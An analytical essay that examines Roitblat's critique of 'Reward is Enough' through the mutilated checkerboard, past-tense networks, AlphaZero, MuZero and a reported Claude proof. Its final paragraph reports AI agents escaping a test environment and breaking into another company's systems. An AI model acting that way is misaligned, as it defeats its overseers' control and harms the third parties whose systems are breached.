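Roitblat's example is the mutilated checkerboard. An ordinary board has 32 black and 32 red squares, which 32 dominoes can cover, each covering two squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two red squares at opposite corners are cut off. One approach is to try arrangements one by one, but a full board has more than 12 million of them. A better approach is to notice that each domino covers one black square and one red one. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each, but the cut board has 32 black squares and 30 red ones, so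 they can't cover it. The same argument works for larger boards, where a brute-force search would have to start again.

A reward for each covered square would not lead a learner to this argument. The learner would soon place 30 dominoes, covering 60 of the 62 squares, and would seem nearly finished. But the last two squares would both be black, however the dominoes were rearranged.

Roitblat grants that current models can repeat the colouring argument, because people have published it widely, but he denies that they could solve "insight problems for which there is no known answer". He borrows an image from the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which a person looking for a diamond in a dark room can either grope along the floor or look for the light switch. Roitblat thinks a current model can do either, but cannot change from one to the other unless its designers built in both.

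On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace of the rotation. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation keeps at least one line in place. The open question concerned Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. It asked whether every bounded linear operator (one that cannot stretch things without limit) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing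 an operator that has no such subspace.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reran the formal version of Claude's proof, which passed three independent proof checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. This matters because people had already found counterexamples in other kinds of space. A Google DeepMind catalogue lists one that Per Enflo submitted in 1981 and one that Charles Read published in 1985. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another decades-old problem.

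Roitblat could reply that he was writing about the models of 2025. But he presented the limit as a consequence of how such models work, and he expected general intelligence to need inventions that nobody had yet made. He could also say that Claude solved the problem by blind trial and error, since he argues in the same paper that success on a problem does not reveal the method. That is a fair warning about judging how the model worked, though it could not simply have tried every bounded operator, because there are infinitely many. However, he predicted that models would not solve such problems by any method, and that prediction was wrong.

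The result also limits what one can conclude from the typing example. A proof checker can verify a correct proof that nobody had written before, so a reward based on the checker would not contain the answer in the way the letter-by-letter reward does.

But Claude's proof does not show that reward alone is enough. Models like Claude learn from vast amounts of human writing before any reinforcement learning, which is part of what Roitblat calls their "anthropogenic debt". That writing probably included the work of Enflo and Read, and nobody has shown that a learner without it could have found the counterexample by trial and error.

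## Who frames the problem for the learner

Roitblat's central objection to "Reward is Enough" is that someone has to choose the states, actions and reward before reinforcement learning can begin. He thinks choosing them is the hard part of general intelligence.

Roitblat uses a distinction that Herbert Simon drew in 1973. A problem is well-structured if it has a definite test for a solution, a set of states leading from the start to the goal, and a set of moves between states. Chess has all three, but the flooding of Venice has none until somebody decides whether to raise the city, build barriers at the entrance to the lagoon, or reduce the carbon in the atmosphere. Once people have chosen barriers, defined a flood, and decided how much weight to give shipping delays, a reinforcement learner could work out when to close the barriers, but on Roitblat's account it could not have framed the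 problem that way itself.

### Verbs, rats and pigeons

Roitblat's main historical example is the 1986 neural network that learned to put English verbs into the past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland explained in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1985), an early version of the work, that they wanted the network to behave as if it knew the rule for regular verbs without containing the rule anywhere. They gave it pairs such as "look" and "looked", starting with 10 very common verbs and then adding 410 others. This was not reinforcement learning, because the network saw the correct answer every time, but the question of who prepared the problem still applies.

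The network needed an input of fixed size, so Rumelhart and McClelland coded each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" gives three triples: (start of word, k, long a), (k, long a, m) and (long a, m, end of word). With 35 sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would have required nearly two billion connections. So they described the triples by features of their sounds, such as whether a sound is a vowel, where in the mouth it is made, and whether the vocal cords vibrate. They kept 460 combinations of these features.

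These features are very convenient for English because the regular past-tense ending depends only on the verb's last sound. Verbs ending in t or d take an extra syllable, as in "patted"; those ending in other unvoiced consonants take a t sound, as in "sacked"; and all others take a d sound, as in "sagged". The network still had to learn which features went with which ending, but it did not have to discover that some sounds are voiced or that the end of a word is special.

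Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever objected to this in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning* (1988), arguing that such models "have linguistic rule-based representations built in". They called these built-in assumptions TRICS, short for "the representations it crucially supposes". According to Ling's *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, Lachter and Bever pointed out that the network could not have achieved its results without TRICS.

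Roitblat writes in TechTalks that the encoding "just happened to reflect" what the network was supposed to learn, and he calls it an unrecognised fortunate choice. But Rumelhart and McClelland did recognise it. They wrote that they wanted "a natural basis for generalizations to emerge", and they deliberately blurred the code by also switching on most of the similar features, so that the network would generalise faster. This probably strengthens Roitblat's point, since the designers evidently thought the network needed the help. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes further help with the network's output. For each test verb, Rumelhart and McClelland hand-picked some likely answers, such as "break", "broke", "brake" and "braked", and chose the one closest to what the network produced.

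A fixed code can also make learning impossible. Kirov and Cotterell repeat an example from the Australian language Oykangand, in which "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight. Both words contain the same five triples, so a network that uses this code can't distinguish them, however long it trains.

Models of the past tense support fairly well Downes's reply that neural networks eventually do what such arguments rule out. The 1986 network gave wrong or ambiguous answers for 37 of 86 unfamiliar verbs, according to Ling. Kirov and Cotterell's network reads a verb one sound at a time and has no built-in phonetic features, so it has to learn its own representation of each sound. They report that it overcomes most of the old criticisms. But people took three decades to develop that network, and they still gave it a list of sounds, pairs of verb forms and the task of turning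 one form into the other. In *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) identify the sound code and the task as the parts of the 1986 network that were specific to language. The later network learned much of the sound code itself, but people still chose the task.

Roitblat sees a similar head start in Skinner's experiments. Skinner tested rats in a bare box with a lever and a feeder, and pigeons in a box with a grain feeder and a "pecking key", a plastic disc on the wall that could light up. A rat with little else to do will touch the lever anyway, and Roitblat writes that pigeons peck a lit key in a dark box "even without a reward". Researchers nonetheless treated the lever and the key as arbitrary choices for years.

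Roitblat cites no experiment for this. In the best-known one, published by Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins in 1968, the key lit up shortly before grain arrived, whether or not the pigeon pecked, so the birds did get food, though not for pecking. Either way, the experimenters had picked an action that the animal was already inclined to perform, which made reward look more powerful than it was. This is a better argument against Skinner than against the DeepMind paper. Silver and colleagues can reply that the pigeon's inclination also came from reward, in the form of reproductive success over many generations, although a computer's built-in inclinations come from its designers.

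### What AlphaZero was given

Roitblat thinks DeepMind made a similarly fortunate choice with AlphaZero. He objects to the claim that it learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. That phrase comes from the 2018 paper on AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, whose authors include Silver but not his three co-authors on "Reward is Enough".

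Given a board position, AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the game's final result on a scale from −1 to +1. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. It favours branches that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried, and uses the network's estimates to evaluate the positions it reaches.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The program then searches down the tree 800 times, trying the moves 200, 500 and 100 times respectively. It tries the second move most often because that move keeps leading to good positions. It will probably play that move, and training will shift the network's probabilities towards 25, 62.5 and 12.5 per cent. When the game ends, training also shifts the network's estimates towards the actual result. AlphaZero then plays itself again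 with the improved network.

AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, the reward, the search method and the idea of having it play against itself. They also fixed the form of a move. In Go, the network has 362 outputs for moves, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. So, as Roitblat says, AlphaZero does not have to learn that it can't stack the stones into piles or throw the board on the floor. It learned which moves are good and which positions are winning.

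The 2018 paper discloses most of this help. But in a passage that Roitblat quotes, it explains "tabula rasa" as "without domain-specific human knowledge or data", which is an exaggeration, because the rules of chess are human knowledge about chess. Roitblat also exaggerates when he writes that AlphaZero's contribution is "largely the human intelligence that went into designing it". Before training, AlphaZero already had the rules, the search tree and everything else its designers gave it, and it played more or less at random. Self-play, which depended on the designers' help, then improved it enough to beat the strongest programs in the world.

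In "Reward is Enough", Silver and colleagues accept that agents may need innate knowledge in some environments. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They write that such knowledge can come "through evolution in natural agents and by design in artificial agents". They expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer, partly because useful innate knowledge is hard to construct.

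Silver and colleagues concede that people will do some of the framing, but whether that concedes Roitblat's point depends on how much framing he demands of the learner. If a general intelligence has to supply its own actions and ultimate goals, then people don't qualify either, since nobody chose to have hands or to feel hunger. But people can find new problems to solve with the bodies and drives they have. A squirrel's paws and hunger are fixed too, but nobody sets it the problem of where to hide its nuts. Silver and colleagues expect an artificial agent with a single reward to find its own subgoals in the same way.

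That answer is good in principle, but AlphaZero provides little support for it. People set up the Go problem so that AlphaZero could do nothing except play Go. Better evidence would be an agent with a general-purpose body, or free use of a computer, that worked out for itself what was worth doing.

### What later systems learned for themselves

In a March 2021 email to TechTalks, Roitblat wrote that nobody had a method for generating representations, goals or "optimizations". DeepMind already had a partial method for generating representations, and its researchers later found one for part of the optimisation. The table shows who or what supplied each part of four DeepMind systems.

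| | AlphaZero (2018) | MuZero (2020) | Stochastic MuZero (2022) | Learned update rule (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, actions and reward | People | People | People | People |
| Model of what a move leads to | People | Learned | Learned | None |
| Model of dice and other chance events | None | None | Learned | None |
| Rule for learning from experience | People | People | People | Learned |

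AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), learns a model to use instead of the rules. It turns its observations into a list of numbers, its internal state, and learns to predict how each action would change that state and what reward would follow. It then searches through these predicted states. The internal state need not resemble a board, because it is trained only to predict rewards, results and good moves. MuZero at least matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

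MuZero had learned its own representation of a game's states seven months before Roitblat's essay, which discusses only AlphaZero. Roitblat's better reply would be that people still supplied the controls, the score, the search method and a simulator to play in, so MuZero never had to work out that it was playing a game. They also gave it the legal moves for the current position, though not for the future positions it considered in its search. Roitblat could also repeat his point that a network's structure limits the representations it can reach, but the same is true of brains.

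Roitblat also wrote that there was no evidence that AlphaZero could learn "Monopoly or even parchisi". He was right about AlphaZero, whose search cannot represent dice rolls. Stochastic MuZero, from Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues' *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), handles chance by splitting each turn in two. It learns to predict the position after a player's move, then the random events that could follow and how likely each is. It matched or beat the best existing programs at backgammon and 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, and it remained superhuman at Go.

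Parchisi is a race game with dice, like backgammon, though usually for four players. The extra players are unlikely to make it impossible for reinforcement learning, and dice have not been an obstacle since the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. Monopoly is harder because the players bargain.

The learned update rule takes over more of the designers' work. An update rule determines how an agent changes after each piece of experience. In AlphaZero, people wrote the rule, which moves the probabilities towards the search's results and the estimates towards the game's result. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, used a second neural network for part of this job. It sets targets for the agent's actions and predictions, including some predictions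 whose meaning nobody has specified. The researchers ran many agents on many games and adjusted the second network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward.

The learning rule discovered on the 57 Atari games beat human-designed rules on those games, and it also worked well on games not used to discover it. People still chose the games, built the networks, and wrote the procedure for improving the second network. Tracing the process back always leads to a person, but that person's contribution becomes more general with each step back. A procedure for finding learning rules contains much less information about any particular game than AlphaZero's list of legal moves does.

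None of this helps with the goals on Roitblat's list. In all four systems, people decided what would count as success.

### Anthropogenic debt

By 2025, Roitblat had turned to language models, and he lists 17 human contributions that make up their anthropogenic debt. They include the training data, the number and types of layers in the network, the method of turning words into numbers, the training task, the choice of problems, the measures of progress, the human feedback and the prompt. He lists one machine contribution, "Parameter adjustments through gradient descent", which means changing the network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. He compares the model to a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish line and then walks across it.

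Roitblat's list is a useful reminder of what humans contribute, but its count of 17 human entries to one machine entry is misleading. Choosing the problem is framing, but the number of layers in a network is more like something that genes determine for a brain. The machine has only one entry because Roitblat describes its work at the lowest possible level, at which everything AlphaZero learned about chess, Go and shogi would also count as one entry. Roitblat also lists "Parameter optimization method" as a human contribution, although Oh and colleagues' rule was itself produced by parameter adjustment.

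Roitblat is more persuasive about particular cases. One is the Bongard problem, in which the solver sees six drawings that share a feature and six that lack it, and has to name the feature. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do passably on a simplified version, where it had to choose which of two images belonged with the first group rather than name the feature. He had also pretrained it on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence was Kharagorgiev's, and he seems to be right about this system.

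The case fits Roitblat's warning that success on a test does not show how it was achieved, just as missing cookies do not show who took them. His main example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. He suggests that a developer could generate all the suitable patterns, pay people to label them, and let the model report the labels. The largest grids, 30 by 30 with ten colours, allow 10⁹⁰⁰ colourings, so the developer would need a very good idea of which patterns were suitable. Still, a score alone cannot rule out a shortcut of this kind.

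Researchers can make a shortcut less likely, for instance by using new problems or changing the features it would rely on. Roitblat calls for careful experiments to test whether a skill is general. His argument also gives him less reason to be confident, because if a correct answer does not reveal how the model found it, it also does not show that people did the hard part. He points out that we know how these models were trained, but we can know that a model learned by predicting text without knowing what procedures it learned.

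Roitblat wrote that much of solving an ill-structured problem is "framing it in a useful way and determining what approaches to try". The Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem found an approach that worked, but mathematicians had posed the problem decades earlier. A model that identified a neglected problem, explained why it mattered and solved it would be stronger evidence against his critique.

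Roitblat also concludes that models that depend on people this much "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". He expects the danger to come from the stupidity of AI and from people who believe in it too readily. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had left their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Those agents depended on human designers and human data as much as any others, and that dependence did not keep them under control. Roitblat's inference was doubtful even without this example, because something that depends on people to build and fuel it can still escape their control, as a car does when it rolls away down a hill.
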